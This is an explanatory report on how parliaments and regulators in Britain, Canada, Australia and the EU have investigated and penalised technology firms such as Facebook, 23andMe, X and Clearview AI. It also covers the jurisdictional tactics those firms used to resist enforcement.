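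Zuckerberg wrote some of the emails. In October 2012 he considered charging developers around ten cents per user each year, which they could pay by buying advertisements. He also doubted that data passing from one developer to another posed much of a risk, which the Cambridge Analytica scandal showed it did more than five years later. In January 2013, on the day Twitter launched the video app Vine, a colleague suggested cutting off Vine's access to Facebook's friend lists, and Zuckerberg replied, "Yup, go for it."

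Mark Zuckerberg had never personally answered the committee's letters, but he responded on his Facebook page within four hours of the emails being published. He wrote that the emails showed only part of the company's discussions, and that Facebook had changed its platform to stop "sketchy apps" from abusing people's data. Facebook also denied giving major advertisers preferential access, according to The Washington Post (2018).

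The documents need careful reading, because they came from one side of a lawsuit and the committee chose which ones to publish. In London, for example, Collins had already cited an email suggesting that Facebook had known about Russian misuse of its data systems. According to Techdirt, the rest of the thread showed that an employee had raised the alarm too soon and that the activity was not Russian. Allan declined to discuss the documents because of the California order.

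Six4Three eventually lost its case. In *Six4Three v. Facebook* (2025), the California Court of Appeal upheld an award of $683,417.50 in legal fees against Six4Three. The judges relied largely on section 230, an American law that protects online services from many kinds of lawsuit, so the ruling did not settle whether the committee had interpreted the emails correctly.

Journalists obtained similar evidence without a parliamentary order. In December 2018 the *New York Times* used other internal documents to report that Facebook had given Microsoft, Amazon and Spotify preferential access to data. The following month Reveal, an American news organisation, persuaded a court to unseal 135 pages about how Facebook had profited from children's spending on games. Going to court was slower than using a parliamentary order, but it did not require anyone to defy a judge.

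### Promises

In Ottawa, the members pressed the companies' executives for commitments, but Hemmadi wrote that the executives "largely avoided making" them. Google, Facebook and Twitter all welcomed more regulation in their opening statements. Facebook's Kevin Chan praised the EU's and Canada's privacy laws as models for other countries. Google's Derek Slater asked for clear definitions of unlawful content and warned against "disproportionate penalties".

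The firms showed less enthusiasm for regulation when the questions became more specific. The Canadian MP Nathaniel Erskine-Smith asked whether competition authorities should consider privacy in merger reviews. Chan answered that competition policy and privacy policy were "quite different", and neither Google nor Twitter offered a view. Soltani had given the London session a reason to be wary of general support for regulation when he said that Facebook had publicly backed a new privacy law in California while privately lobbying against it.

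Questioning several firms together did help Collins on one point. YouTube had removed a doctored video that made Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, appear to slur her words, but Facebook had left it up. Collins used YouTube's decision to argue that Facebook could remove the video too. Facebook's Neil Potts defended leaving it up with a warning and did not commit to removing it.

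Facebook and Google signed a declaration on protecting the Canadian election shortly before the Ottawa hearing, the Columbia Journalism Review noted. The declaration was a voluntary agreement with Canada's government. The approaching hearing may have encouraged the firms to sign, but there is no direct evidence that it did. Facebook still would not promise to remove false reports about the election.

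### Laws

The British committee's final report proposed a compulsory code of ethics for technology companies, with an independent regulator to oversee it. An industry levy would fund the regulator, which could demand information from companies and take them to court, where they could face large fines. On 8 April 2019, seven weeks after the report, the British government published its Online Harms White Paper, a plan for new legislation that included an independent regulator and a "duty of care" for social media companies. vLex's *DCMS Select Committee And ICO Slam Government's Failure* traces both measures to the committee's report.

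The IGC was probably less influential than the order of events suggests. The British committee's interim report had called for clear legal liabilities in July 2018, four months before the London session. In October the minister responsible told the committee that its work would help his department before the department wrote the White Paper. The duty of care also had another source. Lorna Woods, the law professor who later spoke at the Dublin session, told a parliamentary committee that the idea came from her research with the Carnegie UK Trust, a charitable foundation. She thought it had inspired the White Paper, according to a UK Parliament transcript.

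Ministers also faced other pressures. In early 2019 the health secretary warned platforms to remove material about suicide and self-harm in response to the death of Molly Russell, a 14-year-old whose Instagram account contained such material. Another minister complained that platforms had agreed to at least fifteen voluntary codes since 2008 and that the approach had failed.

The White Paper was weakest on the issue that had brought the IGC together. In July 2019 the committee criticised the government for failing to deal with online political advertising. By then Collins had set up a sub-committee, which he called an "institutional home", to continue the work on disinformation, according to Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 4th April 2019* (2019).

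The Online Safety Act became law in October 2023, nearly five years after the London hearing. It made Ofcom, the broadcasting regulator, responsible for online safety and gave it powers to demand information and impose fines, much as the committee had proposed. Collins influenced the Act more directly in 2021, as chair of the joint committee of MPs and peers that examined the draft bill. The British inquiry seems to have helped build support for a regulator, but it is much harder to identify a clause in the Act that depended on the eight foreign delegations attending the hearing.

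Some countries legislated without waiting for others. Germany's law requiring platforms to remove hate speech took effect in January 2018, before the IGC existed. By early 2019, one in six of Facebook's moderators worked in Germany, which the British committee cited as "practical evidence that legislation can work". None of the three joint hearings produced such an easily measured change in a firm's operations.

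### Fines

The penalties for the Cambridge Analytica affair also came from elsewhere. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's privacy regulator, fined Facebook £500,000 on 25 October 2018, six days before Collins and Zimmer sent their first joint letter to Zuckerberg. The fine was the maximum under the law that applied at the time. Facebook took in that much revenue about every five minutes in the last quarter of 2018. It appealed, arguing that the ICO had no evidence that anyone had shared British users' data, but dropped the appeal a year later and paid without admitting liability.

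In July 2019 the FTC announced a $5 billion settlement with Facebook, nearly 8,000 times the British fine. The FTC had opened its investigation in March 2018, eight months before the IGC first met, and the 2011 settlement gave it a strong legal basis for a penalty. The British committee hoped its documents would help regulators, and the documents may have drawn investigators' attention to particular emails. But the FTC could already demand Facebook's papers under its own powers.

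Regulators also gave parliamentarians information. The ICO told the British committee that three senior Facebook managers had exchanged emails about the Cambridge Analytica breach before the press first reported it in December 2015. The committee kept their names confidential at the ICO's request. Elizabeth Denham, who led the ICO, heard Allan's evidence in London and concluded that Facebook would not change its business model without "a legal order compelling a change".

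### How participants and critics judged the hearings

Participants valued the publicity and the contacts. In remarks that Savoie and Thibodeau collected in 2019, Erskine-Smith wrote that the collaboration had raised public awareness "in a way that no single parliamentary committee would have been able to do". Charlie Angus, another Canadian member, thought it had put serious questions on the record and was giving other countries a road map for new laws. Zimmer stressed the value of sharing knowledge among legislators looking for the same answers.

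These were the organisers' own assessments, but some evidence supports them. CNN, Politico and the Daily Mail all covered the Ottawa summons, considerably more foreign press attention than Canadian committees usually get. American officials introduced the members to some of the experts who testified there. But Zimmer said that MPs from New Zealand had been interested in attending and could not afford to.

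Critics thought the hearings were mostly for show. The Columbia Journalism Review saw the summonses mainly as a way for governments to signal how much they wanted to hear from Zuckerberg. Techdirt called the London session a "bizarre show trial" and accused Collins of abusing a rarely used power to seize the documents. In the Scottish Daily Mail, Quentin Letts described Collins as "publicity-prone", according to a press digest on the Danish parliament's website. The procedure gave the critics some support, since the foreign members in London could question witnesses but could not vote, and were formally witnesses themselves.

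The IGC could not compel the people it most wanted to hear from, as its critics said. But a hearing can be useful without a sanction if it gives legislators evidence for a law or gives a regulator a lead, and Allan's admission about Zuckerberg was evidence of that kind. The participants' claim to have built something lasting is harder to defend. Erskine-Smith wrote that the IGC had "established a framework for continued co-operation", but that framework produced only one more parliamentary hearing.

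## How do regulators in different countries act together against one firm?

Cooperation between regulators has lasted longer than the IGC did and has more legal support. Privacy regulators have probably gone furthest. In 2016 the Canadian and Australian regulators published joint findings on a data breach at Ashley Madison, a dating site for people seeking affairs. In 2024 and 2025 the Canadian and British regulators jointly investigated 23andMe, an American genetic testing company.

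### The steps of a joint investigation

Two regulators usually start with a memorandum of understanding, a written agreement on how they will ask each other for help and protect each other's documents. They can negotiate it themselves without waiting for a treaty. But a memorandum normally isn't legally binding, and it cannot override the secrecy laws that apply to each regulator.

Confidentiality laws can be strict, because companies give regulators security details, trade secrets and customers' data, often under compulsion. Canada's privacy commissioner may not disclose the contents of a company's data breach report, except under a few provisions of the statute. In Britain, staff of the Information Commissioner's Office commit a crime if they knowingly disclose confidential information without lawful authority. Regulators therefore need a legal power to share information, called an information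 gateway, before they can exchange evidence, and only a legislature can create one.

In 2010, Canada's Parliament gave the federal privacy commissioner the power to share information with foreign bodies. The power is in section 23.1 of the Government of Canada's *Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act* (2000), the main federal privacy law for businesses. The foreign body must have duties similar to the commissioner's or deal with conduct much like a breach of Canadian privacy law. The information must also be relevant to a foreign case about such conduct, or the commissioner must need to share it to get useful information in return.

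In Canada, the commissioner can legally share information with a foreign regulator only if the two have a written memorandum. It must limit sharing to what is necessary and restrict the information's use to the original purpose. The recipient must keep the information confidential and get the commissioner's express consent before passing it on.

A foreign parliamentary committee would struggle to meet these conditions. It does not have a privacy commissioner's duties, and it usually wants to publish what it obtains, as the British committee did with Facebook's emails in 2018. The Canadian commissioner can publish information in the public interest, and any committee could then read it, but section 23.1 provides no obvious way to share confidential evidence with a foreign committee.

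Once the regulators can share evidence, they may divide the subjects of the investigation between them, or send joint letters and hold joint interviews. Signing a joint letter does not give a Canadian official a British regulator's power to demand documents. The regulators can then agree on one account of the facts and each apply their own laws to it. Each regulator can impose a penalty only on its own, and only if its legislature has given it the power to do so.

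### The investigation of 23andMe

Between April and September 2023, an attacker got into 18,222 accounts at 23andMe by credential stuffing, or trying passwords stolen from other websites. A feature that let customers share details with their genetic relatives then gave the attacker access to the personal information of almost 7 million people, including nearly 320,000 in Canada and more than 155,000 in Britain. These figures come from the Canadian and British regulators' shared findings, in the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Joint investigation into a data breach at 23andMe* (2025).

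23andMe missed several warnings. In July 2023 the attacker logged in to one account more than a million times in a day, which crashed the platform. The company confirmed the breach only in October, after an employee saw a post on Reddit offering customers' data for sale. The attacker had sorted some of the data by ethnic background, with labels such as "Chinese Ancestry".

In June 2024 the two offices told 23andMe that they would investigate together. Their memorandum relied on section 23.1 in Canada and on Article 50 of the UK's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which deals with international cooperation. They sent one set of questions on 20 June. In November they jointly interviewed the company's software architect, head of security and data privacy officer by video, according to the ICO's *Penalty Notice* (2025). Doing much of the main evidence-gathering together also spared the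 company from answering two sets of questions.

The regulators' first joint letter revealed that 23andMe had not given them the same information. In December 2023 the company told the Canadian office that the attacker had also accessed some customers' raw DNA data, but it did not tell the ICO. It said the omission was unintentional and that the letter had alerted it to the mistake. It sent the ICO the update on 24 June 2024, four days after the letter and more than six months late. If the regulators had investigated separately, they might have worked from different accounts of the breach for longer.

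Even by working together, the regulators did not get every document they wanted. The company withheld some internal incident logs and the forensic report on the breach, citing legal privilege in Canada, Britain and the United States. Its answers often came late or lacked detail, which it attributed to staff cuts, absences and lawsuits.

The regulators sent 23andMe a joint preliminary report, considered its response and published a joint final report. They agreed that the company should have required customers to confirm their identity with more than a password. The company had left this protection optional, and fewer than 22% of customers used it or a similar safeguard. It said it had wanted to avoid "friction" for users.

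The report states each commissioner's legal conclusions separately, and the conclusions differ slightly. Both commissioners found that 23andMe had failed to protect its customers' data and had left important facts out of its breach notices. The Canadian commissioner also found that the company had taken too long to warn people whose accounts the attacker had entered. The report contains no matching British finding.

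23andMe made the extra login check compulsory about a month after it discovered the breach. The joint investigation began seven months later, so it cannot have caused the change, although the regulators' earlier separate enquiries may have helped. The company kept improving its security, and many of the changes concerned subjects the two offices had raised. The ICO accepted that the main improvements were in place by the end of 2024.

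### Why Britain imposed a fine and Canada did not

In March 2025 the ICO proposed to fine 23andMe £4,593,750. Later that month the company filed for bankruptcy protection in the United States. It argued that a fine would leave less money for customers who were suing it. The ICO decided that a fine was still necessary, but took the company's finances into account and set the amount at £2.31 million (ICO, *23andMe fined £2.31 million for failing to protect UK users’ genetic data*, 2025).

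Canada did not fine 23andMe, even though the breach affected about twice as many Canadians as Britons. Its commissioner had no power to impose a similar penalty, according to CP24's *Joint investigation from Canada and UK says 23andMe failed* (2025). *Third Time's the Charm*, by the law firm Blakes, explains that he acts largely as an ombudsman and cannot order a company to comply with the privacy act. He therefore recorded that 23andMe had broken the law but had since resolved the problems. The evidence against the company was the same in both countries, but only Britain's Parliament had given its regulator the power to fine.

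In the *Statement by the Privacy Commissioner of Canada following an investigation* (Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, 2025), Philippe Dufresne said the joint investigation of 23andMe with the ICO showed the value of "combined powers, resources, and expertise". *Give me more power, privacy commissioner says after toothless 23andMe investigation* (Osman, 2025) reported that he renewed his request for stronger powers the same day. Working with the ICO had given him better evidence, but he still lacked its power to fine.

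The Canadian government introduced Bill C-36 a year later, on 15 June 2026, according to the Parliament of Canada's *An Act to enact the Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act* (2026). A new commission would take over the privacy commissioner's oversight of businesses. According to Gowling WLG, another law firm, the commission could impose penalties of up to C$10 million or 3% of a firm's global revenue, whichever was greater, and some offences would carry a maximum of C$25 million or 5%. The Department of Justice Canada notes that the bill would also provide for information sharing with foreign states, subject to safeguards.

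Two earlier Canadian reform bills died when Parliament's sessions ended. Bill C-36 was still undecided when members prepared to return in September 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *Canada's Bill C-36 sets $10 million privacy fines as Parliament returns*).

Britain's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) fined 23andMe but did not collect the money. The ICO's website now marks the penalty as "not recoverable", according to Decision Marketing's *ICO waves white flag in battle to recover 23&Me fine*. A non-profit founded by 23andMe's former chief executive had bought the company's assets. Jon Baines, a data protection specialist who noticed the entry, could not tell whether the sale had excluded the debt or the company had refused to pay.

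The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's privacy regulator, could ask English courts to enforce its fine against 23andMe, but the company had no establishment in the UK. The ICO's dispute with Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company, also concerns the reach of British privacy law.

The two regulators also used their joint work when 23andMe went bankrupt. Whoever bought the company would acquire the genetic data of millions of people, and the regulators wanted to prevent its misuse during and after the sale (ICO, 2025). They wrote to the US Trustee, the official overseeing the proceedings, to explain what British and Canadian law required, and promised to send the buyer their report. Dufresne said the obligations "should continue to apply to any new owner" (Duball, *23andMe fined 2.31M GBP after UK, Canada data security probe*). The letters could not bind an American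 court, but they made it harder for a buyer to claim it did not know about foreign privacy law.

### Joint statements and a network

Privacy authorities can also publish a shared view without investigating anyone. They do not need an information gateway, because they exchange no confidential evidence. On 24 August 2023 twelve authorities, including Britain's, Canada's and Australia's, issued a joint statement on data scraping, the automated copying of information from websites. They sent it to the owners of YouTube, TikTok, Facebook, LinkedIn, Weibo and X, and invited them to explain how they protected users.

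The authorities' main legal point was that privacy law can still protect personal information after it is posted publicly. They recommended measures such as limiting how many profiles one account can visit in an hour or a day. A second statement, with sixteen signatories, followed in October 2024. It reported that the companies said they already used many of these measures and others, such as page designs that make automated copying harder. The authorities added that platforms must obey privacy law when they use their own users' data to train AI models.

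Any changes the firms made because of these statements are hard to identify. The companies described safeguards they already had, and the authorities did not publish tests of how well those safeguards worked. The statements did give regulators a common reference point. The ICO cited the 2023 statement in its 23andMe penalty notice to explain what scraping is and why it can be dangerous. But a firm that ignored the recommendations would face a penalty only if a regulator separately proved that it had broken a law.

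Online safety regulators have a newer forum, the Global Online Safety Regulators Network. Regulators from Australia, Britain, Fiji and Ireland founded it in November 2022, and others, including those of France, South Korea and South Africa, joined later. Its members compare methods and publish an index of their powers, as well as common positions such as a 2024 statement on making national rules more coherent. This work may help a country writing its first online safety law. The network cannot investigate or fine a platform, so it has much less direct effect on a firm than an investigation does.

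Membership in the network does not guarantee access to other members' evidence. Under Britain's Online Safety Act, Ofcom can share online safety information with foreign regulators that ministers have listed in regulations. The first list, from 2024, included the European Commission and Australia's regulator but not Fiji's, although Fiji was a founding member.

### The response to Grok's images

In early January 2026, users of X were sharing sexualised images of real people, including children, that they had created with Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Ofcom contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation a week later (Ofcom, 2026). By then two Asian governments had blocked Grok, and several more regulators opened or extended cases over the next five weeks.

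| Date in 2026 | Who acted | Legal basis | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–11 January | Indonesia and Malaysia | National communications rules | Temporarily blocked Grok |
| 12 January | Ofcom | UK Online Safety Act | Opened an investigation into X |
| 15 January | Canada's privacy commissioner | Federal privacy act | Extended an existing investigation into X |
| 26 January | European Commission | EU Digital Services Act | Opened an investigation into X |
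| 3 February | ICO | UK data protection law | Opened an investigation into X and xAI |
| 17 February | Ireland's Data Protection Commission, X's lead authority in the EU | GDPR | Opened an inquiry into X |

These regulators examined the same images but asked different legal questions. The law firm RPC's *Online safety regulators investigate X over Grok AI chatbot images* explains that the British act requires platforms to take proportionate measures to protect users from illegal content, while the EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce systemic risks. Privacy regulators ask whether a company had a lawful basis for using someone's personal data. Ofcom can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue, compared with 6% under the Digital Services Act.

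Even within Britain, responsibility was split between regulators. Grok was available through X and as a separate service, and Ofcom concluded it could not investigate the creation of illegal images on the separate service. The Online Safety Act generally does not cover an image that a chatbot makes for one user without searching the internet, unless the image is pornographic or the user can share it with other users of the service. The ICO, however, could examine xAI's development of Grok under privacy law. Ofcom said any change to its powers was a matter for the government and Parliament.

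X responded before most of the investigations had begun. By 15 January, it had said it had taken measures to stop people using the Grok account to make intimate images. Ofcom (2026) welcomed this but kept its case open. X also said Grok would stop "undressing" real people in jurisdictions where this is illegal, according to IT Brief UK's *Ofcom probes X over Grok deepfake sexual imagery risk* (2026).

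That second promise tied the protection to national law. On 6 February it became a crime in Britain to create or request such an image, but other countries had different rules. If X applied the restriction according to where the user was, someone in a country with weaker laws could still have made an image of a person in Britain. There was also evidence that the measures did not fully work. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) reported that a Reuters investigation found Grok still producing sexualised images even when users said the people shown had not consented, but it did not say when the tests took place.

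Ofcom's case was still open in mid-October, nine months after it began, according to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). The regulator was now deciding whether X had broken the law. It had found that some users who had not verified their age could see pornography on X, and X had since changed its systems to block their access. Ofcom therefore narrowed the rest of the case to illegal content and how X handles reports and complaints, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation.

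Regulators responded to Grok mostly in parallel. Ofcom said it was working closely with the ICO "and others", so the regulators were at least in contact, and they may have shared information confidentially through legal gateways. But they opened their cases separately over several weeks, and there appears to have been no joint cross-border investigation like the one Britain and Canada had run on 23andMe. X could answer each regulator under a different law and vary what Grok did by country.

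Acting separately made the first response faster. Ofcom opened its investigation a week after contacting X, whereas the British and Canadian regulators announced their joint investigation eight months after 23andMe disclosed its breach. The attack on 23andMe had already ended, but people were still making images with Grok, so delaying the Grok investigations to agree on shared questions would have been harder to justify. X announced its changes within days of the first national blocks and Ofcom's investigation. Public anger and criticism from the British government also put pressure on the company, so it is impossible to say how much any one regulator achieved.

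## How have firms used the differences between jurisdictions?

Firms can adjust their conduct from country to country. X, for example, said it would stop Grok "undressing" real people only where the law forbade it. Firms can also influence which country's regulator supervises them and which country's law governs their users' contracts. They can argue in court that a foreign regulator's law does not apply to them, and they can respond more fully to some countries than to others. Sometimes this amounts to avoiding a law, but courts have accepted some of the firms' objections.

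### Choosing a base in Europe

The EU's privacy law, the GDPR, has applied in every member state since 25 May 2018, but a company that operates across the EU deals mainly with one privacy regulator, its lead authority, in the country where it has its main European office. This saves the company from a separate investigation in each member state. It also gives the company some influence over who supervises it, because it chooses where to put that office. Facebook, Google and Twitter all chose Dublin, so many of the largest cases fell to Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC).

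Facebook set up its Irish subsidiary in 2008 and took advantage of the country's low corporate taxes, according to SBS News' *Facebook user terms limit EU privacy law* (2018). The GDPR did not apply until ten years later, so escaping it is very unlikely to have been the reason for the move. But the choice of Ireland still mattered once the GDPR made the Irish regulator responsible for Facebook's users across the EU.

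A lead authority cannot settle a cross-border case alone. The 2021 case against WhatsApp, Facebook's messaging service, went through every stage of the procedure. It concerned whether WhatsApp had told people clearly enough what it did with their data. The dates below come from a Data Protection Commission summary (2022), and Hunton Privacy Blog's *Irish Commissioner Fines WhatsApp €225 Million for GDPR Violations* (2021) gives both figures for the fine.

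| Stage | What the procedure requires | What happened with WhatsApp |
|---|---|---|
| Draft | The lead authority investigates and drafts a decision | The DPC proposed a fine of €30–50 million |
| Review | The other regulators concerned receive the draft and may object | The DPC sent the draft in December 2020, and eight regulators objected |
| Negotiation | The lead authority tries to reach agreement with the objectors | They did not agree |
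| Dispute resolution | The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, makes a binding decision | The DPC referred the dispute on 3 June 2021, and the board decided it on 28 July |
| Final decision | The lead authority issues a decision that follows the board's | The DPC announced a fine of €225 million on 2 September |

The final fine was at least four and a half times what Ireland had proposed. The law firm DAC Beachcroft noted that the board required the DPC to take account of the turnover of WhatsApp's parent company, Facebook. WhatsApp also had three months to comply instead of six. WhatsApp disputed the findings and the size of the fine, according to The Journal's *'Patent ambiguity': WhatsApp's record €225 million fine underlines grave transparency issues* (2021).

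Critics had long complained that the DPC was slow and soft on the companies it supervised. Lewis Silkin's *Record 225 million fine imposed by DPC in WhatsApp transparency decision* said the board's intervention would do nothing to dispel "a long held view in Europe that Ireland is too lenient". The DPC's earlier penalties gave the critics some support. The Jordan Times' *Ireland fines WhatsApp for breaching EU privacy laws* compared the WhatsApp fine with the DPC's earlier €450,000 fine against Twitter.

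Some facts also count in the DPC's favour. It described its WhatsApp investigation as "lengthy and comprehensive", and when the regulators could not agree, it referred the dispute to the board, as the law required. Eight regulators objected to its draft, but most of the EU's national authorities did not. Ireland was also not the only cause of delay. McCann FitzGerald's *New Regulation to Streamline Cross-Border GDPR Enforcement* attributes the system's problems to differences in procedure and approach among regulators across the EU.

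WhatsApp's base in Ireland did not protect it from a large fine, because regulators elsewhere could overrule the proposal from Ireland's Data Protection Commission. But they had to read the draft, object to it and win the dispute, so a lenient lead authority can still help a company when no other regulator has the time or information to object.

The EU's legislators responded by adopting a procedural regulation on 26 November 2025 (Pingen, 2026, *New Regulation Speeds Up Handling of Cross-Border GDPR Complaints*). It sets common criteria for accepting complaints, binding deadlines for investigations and clearer rights for complainants and companies (CADE Project, *EU adopts new procedural rules to streamline cross-border GDPR enforcement*). The European Parliament also wanted regulators to share an electronic case file, which would give them more information for objections to a draft (European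 Parliament, *Further specifying procedural rules relating to the enforcement*).

The regulation came into force in January 2026 but applies only from 2 April 2027, according to Arthur Cox's *Cross Border Processing Complaints* (2025). It should make it harder for one authority to leave a case unresolved for years. But it keeps the role of lead authority, so a company's choice of base will still determine which authority investigates first.

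### Changing the users' contract

The GDPR covers a company established in the EU even when the people whose data it holds live elsewhere. Everyone who used Facebook outside the United States and Canada had a contract with its Irish company, so the new law was about to protect almost 1.9 billion Facebook users, most of them outside Europe.

In April 2018 Facebook confirmed that it would change its terms so that only European users would still have a contract with Facebook in Ireland. About 1.5 billion users in Africa, Asia, Australia and Latin America would instead have one with the company in California, according to a Reuters report reprinted in Amwal Al Ghad's *Facebook to put 1.5 bln users out of reach*. The change was due to take effect shortly before 25 May. Benton Institute's *Facebook moves 1.5 billion users out of reach* noted that breaches of the GDPR could cost Facebook up to 4%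 of its worldwide turnover.

Facebook played down the change, saying it applied "the same privacy protections everywhere", whichever of its companies a user had an agreement with. Mark Zuckerberg had told Reuters earlier that month that Facebook would apply the EU law globally "in spirit", though SBS News reported that he stopped short of committing to it as the worldwide standard.

If the protections were the same, the new contract mattered mainly when something went wrong. A user in Brazil could no longer rely on the GDPR if Facebook withdrew those protections, and the Irish regulator could not fine Facebook for how it treated that user. Reducing this legal risk is the most plausible reason for the change, and Facebook gave no other reason in its statement.

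The transfer was evidently lawful, and one can defend it on principle. Brazilians did not elect the European Parliament, and European law would have covered them largely by an accident of Facebook's corporate structure. Their own legislature was the more obvious body to protect them. But many countries had weaker privacy laws than the EU, and the timing makes it hard to believe that Facebook acted on principle.

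No legislature seems to have challenged the transfer itself. A Latin American parliament has no say in whether an American firm signs its contracts through Dublin or California, but it can pass a privacy law that applies regardless of the contract. Argentina, Brazil and Singapore, which all had users affected by the transfer, sent legislators to question Facebook in London six months later.

### Clearview AI and the limits of British law

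Clearview AI's software collects images of faces from public web pages and converts each face into numbers it can compare with others. Its database holds tens of billions of images. A client uploads a photograph and receives a report of similar faces and related information. The clients work in national security or criminal law enforcement, according to the summary in the Upper Tribunal's *The Information Commissioner's Office v Clearview AI Inc (Privacy International intervening)* (2025).

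In May 2022 Britain's ICO fined Clearview £7.5 million for collecting images of UK residents and issued an enforcement notice. Clearview appealed to the First-tier Tribunal, disputing both the ICO's findings and its jurisdiction. The tribunal considered jurisdiction first. More than four years after the fine, judges were still considering whether the ICO had the power to impose it, and none had decided whether Clearview broke the law.

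The dispute over the ICO's power concerns both where the GDPR applies and which activities it covers. The GDPR, including the British version, covers a company abroad if its use of data relates to monitoring the behaviour of people in the jurisdiction. But it excludes some matters that EU countries kept under their own control. Clearview won in October 2023, when the tribunal held that the company was within the law's territorial reach but that its activities fell outside the law, as 11KBW's *Upper Tribunal hands down Clearview v ICO judgment* recounts.

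Clearview's argument relied on comity, the principle that states respect each other's authority over their own affairs. It said its work was so closely tied to that of foreign police and security agencies that a British regulator could not control one without interfering with the other. The concern is real, because if the ICO made Clearview delete images, a police force in another country might lose a way to identify suspects.

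The Upper Tribunal rejected the argument on 6 October 2025. It held that the exclusion covered activities that EU states had reserved to themselves, and did not extend to a private company merely because its customers were foreign governments. It also read "monitoring" broadly. Automatically collecting and sorting data so that someone can later profile a person may be enough, even if no human is watching. The law can also cover a company whose data processing relates to its clients' monitoring. In *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025), the ICO welcomed the ruling as confirmation that it could act against companies anywhere in the world that monitored UK residents.

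RPC's *US-based Clearview AI is caught by the reach of UK data protection* (2026) points out that the ruling left open whether the fine should stand. The Upper Tribunal sent that question back to the First-tier Tribunal, but in December 2025 it let Clearview appeal. *Six members of 11KBW in the Court of Appeal on territorial scope* (Crane, 2026) reports that the Court of Appeal heard the case in the week of 19 October 2026. No judgment appears to have followed by early December 2026.

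Clearview told the court that it does not monitor anyone's behaviour and that an order to delete data could end its business (Burt, 2026, *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*). The campaign group Privacy International, which supports the ICO in the case, argued that the appeal must fail if the judges find that Clearview itself monitors people. The group added that Clearview does not claim state immunity for its own activities (Rijo, 2026, *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*).

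Clearview's objection persuaded one tribunal, so it would be unfair to treat the litigation only as evasion, but it has delayed enforcement for a long time. *The Data Brief*, from 5 Essex Chambers, noted that almost three and a half years had passed between the fine and the Upper Tribunal's ruling, and described this as a vivid illustration of how hard it is to regulate global technology. Even if the ICO eventually wins, it may struggle to collect the fine from an American company, as it did with 23andMe.

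### X and a worldwide removal order

On 15 April 2024 an attacker stabbed Bishop Mar Mari Emmanuel during a sermon at a church in Wakeley, a suburb of Sydney. An 11-second video of the attack spread online. Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, said that Google, Microsoft, Snap and TikTok quickly made the video inaccessible on their services. On 16 April the regulator sent formal removal notices to Meta and X. Meta's response satisfied the regulator.

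The notice to X listed 65 posts. X agreed to geoblock them, hiding them from anyone with an Australian internet address. But the many Australians who use a virtual private network (VPN), which can make them appear to be in another country, could still watch the video. The commissioner therefore wanted X to remove the posts worldwide. On 22 April the Federal Court ordered X to hide them from all users while the case continued.

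Three weeks later the same judge, Justice Kennett, refused to extend the order. His reasons in *eSafety Commissioner v X Corp* (Federal Court of Australia, 2024) partly favoured the regulator. He held that the Online Safety Act was concerned with everyone physically in Australia, including VPN users, so a geoblock did not fully remove the video. He also said X could easily have justified deleting the posts. Other platforms had done so, and no American law prevented it.

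However, the Act required X to take only "all reasonable steps", and the judge did not think Australia could reasonably demand a worldwide ban. That would have let an Australian official decide what people in every other country could see, including people with no connection to Australia. It would clash fundamentally with comity, and he would have needed much clearer words from Parliament to conclude that it intended this. He also noted the widespread fear that other governments might use the same power for worse purposes.

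The order would have been largely ineffective anyway. Both sides' experts on American law agreed that a US court would not enforce it. Kennett wrote that courts "rightly hesitate" to make orders they cannot enforce, because doing so can bring the justice system into disrepute.

He ruled only on a temporary order, so a full trial might have ended differently. The commissioner, Julie Inman Grant, dropped the court case in June. She said she had weighed several considerations, "including litigation across multiple cases", and would defend the notice before an administrative tribunal instead, according to eSafety. X called this a win for freedom of speech (Canberra Daily, *X labels eSafety case drop a win for freedom of speech*). The tribunal case ended by agreement in October 2024. eSafety said it preferred to wait for the government's review of the Act, which left the government and Parliament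 to decide whether the regulator needed wider powers.

X had a good legal objection to a worldwide removal order. If Australia can issue one, so can a government that wants to hide evidence of its own crimes, and people elsewhere would lose access to material that is lawful where they live. A geoblock lets each country decide for itself, but people can get around it, and it doesn't protect viewers in countries whose authorities have not yet acted.

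This weakness soon mattered in Britain. On 29 July 2024 Axel Rudakubana, aged 17, searched X for the Wakeley video six minutes before leaving home to carry out an attack in Southport, where he murdered three girls. An X executive later told the public inquiry into the murders that removing the video would be "tyrannical overreach", according to The Independent's *X boss explains why 'horrific' video viewed by Axel Rudakubana wasn't removed*. Nobody can know whether Rudakubana would have acted differently without the video. Kennett had noted that other websites still carried it, though it was harder to find there.

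After the murders, British ministers wrote to platforms asking them to take down the video and other material that Rudakubana had viewed. TikTok and Meta complied, according to Tech Policy Press' *UK inquiry into Southport mass stabbing addresses role of tech platforms*. The argument that had succeeded in Australia was much less useful to X here, because hiding the video in Britain would not have imposed British standards on anyone else. X could still object on free speech grounds, and the ministers' request was not a legal order.

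### Uneven answers

Facebook sent the IGC less senior witnesses than it had sent to Congress and the European Parliament, the best-known example of a firm giving some countries more than others. Such differences do not by themselves prove bad faith. They can result from mistakes, which is how 23andMe explained its incomplete report to the ICO, or from conflicting orders, which Ted Kramer faced over the Six4Three papers. It is easier to tell a real obstacle from reluctance when several firms receive the same demand in the same country.

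Australia's regulator made such a demand in February 2023, when it asked Twitter and several other companies how they dealt with child sexual abuse material. Twitter answered some questions incompletely and left others blank, according to Information Age's *X to pay $750,000 over Australian child safety failures*. Twitter merged into X Corp the month after the notice arrived, and X argued that the merger meant the notice no longer bound it (China Daily, 2026).

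This was a much weaker objection than the one X raised over the Wakeley video, because the regulator wanted information about safety measures and was not trying to control what people in other countries could see. If a merger could cancel such a notice, any company could escape one by reorganising itself. The Federal Court rejected X's challenge in October 2024, and eSafety records that X lost its appeal in July 2025.

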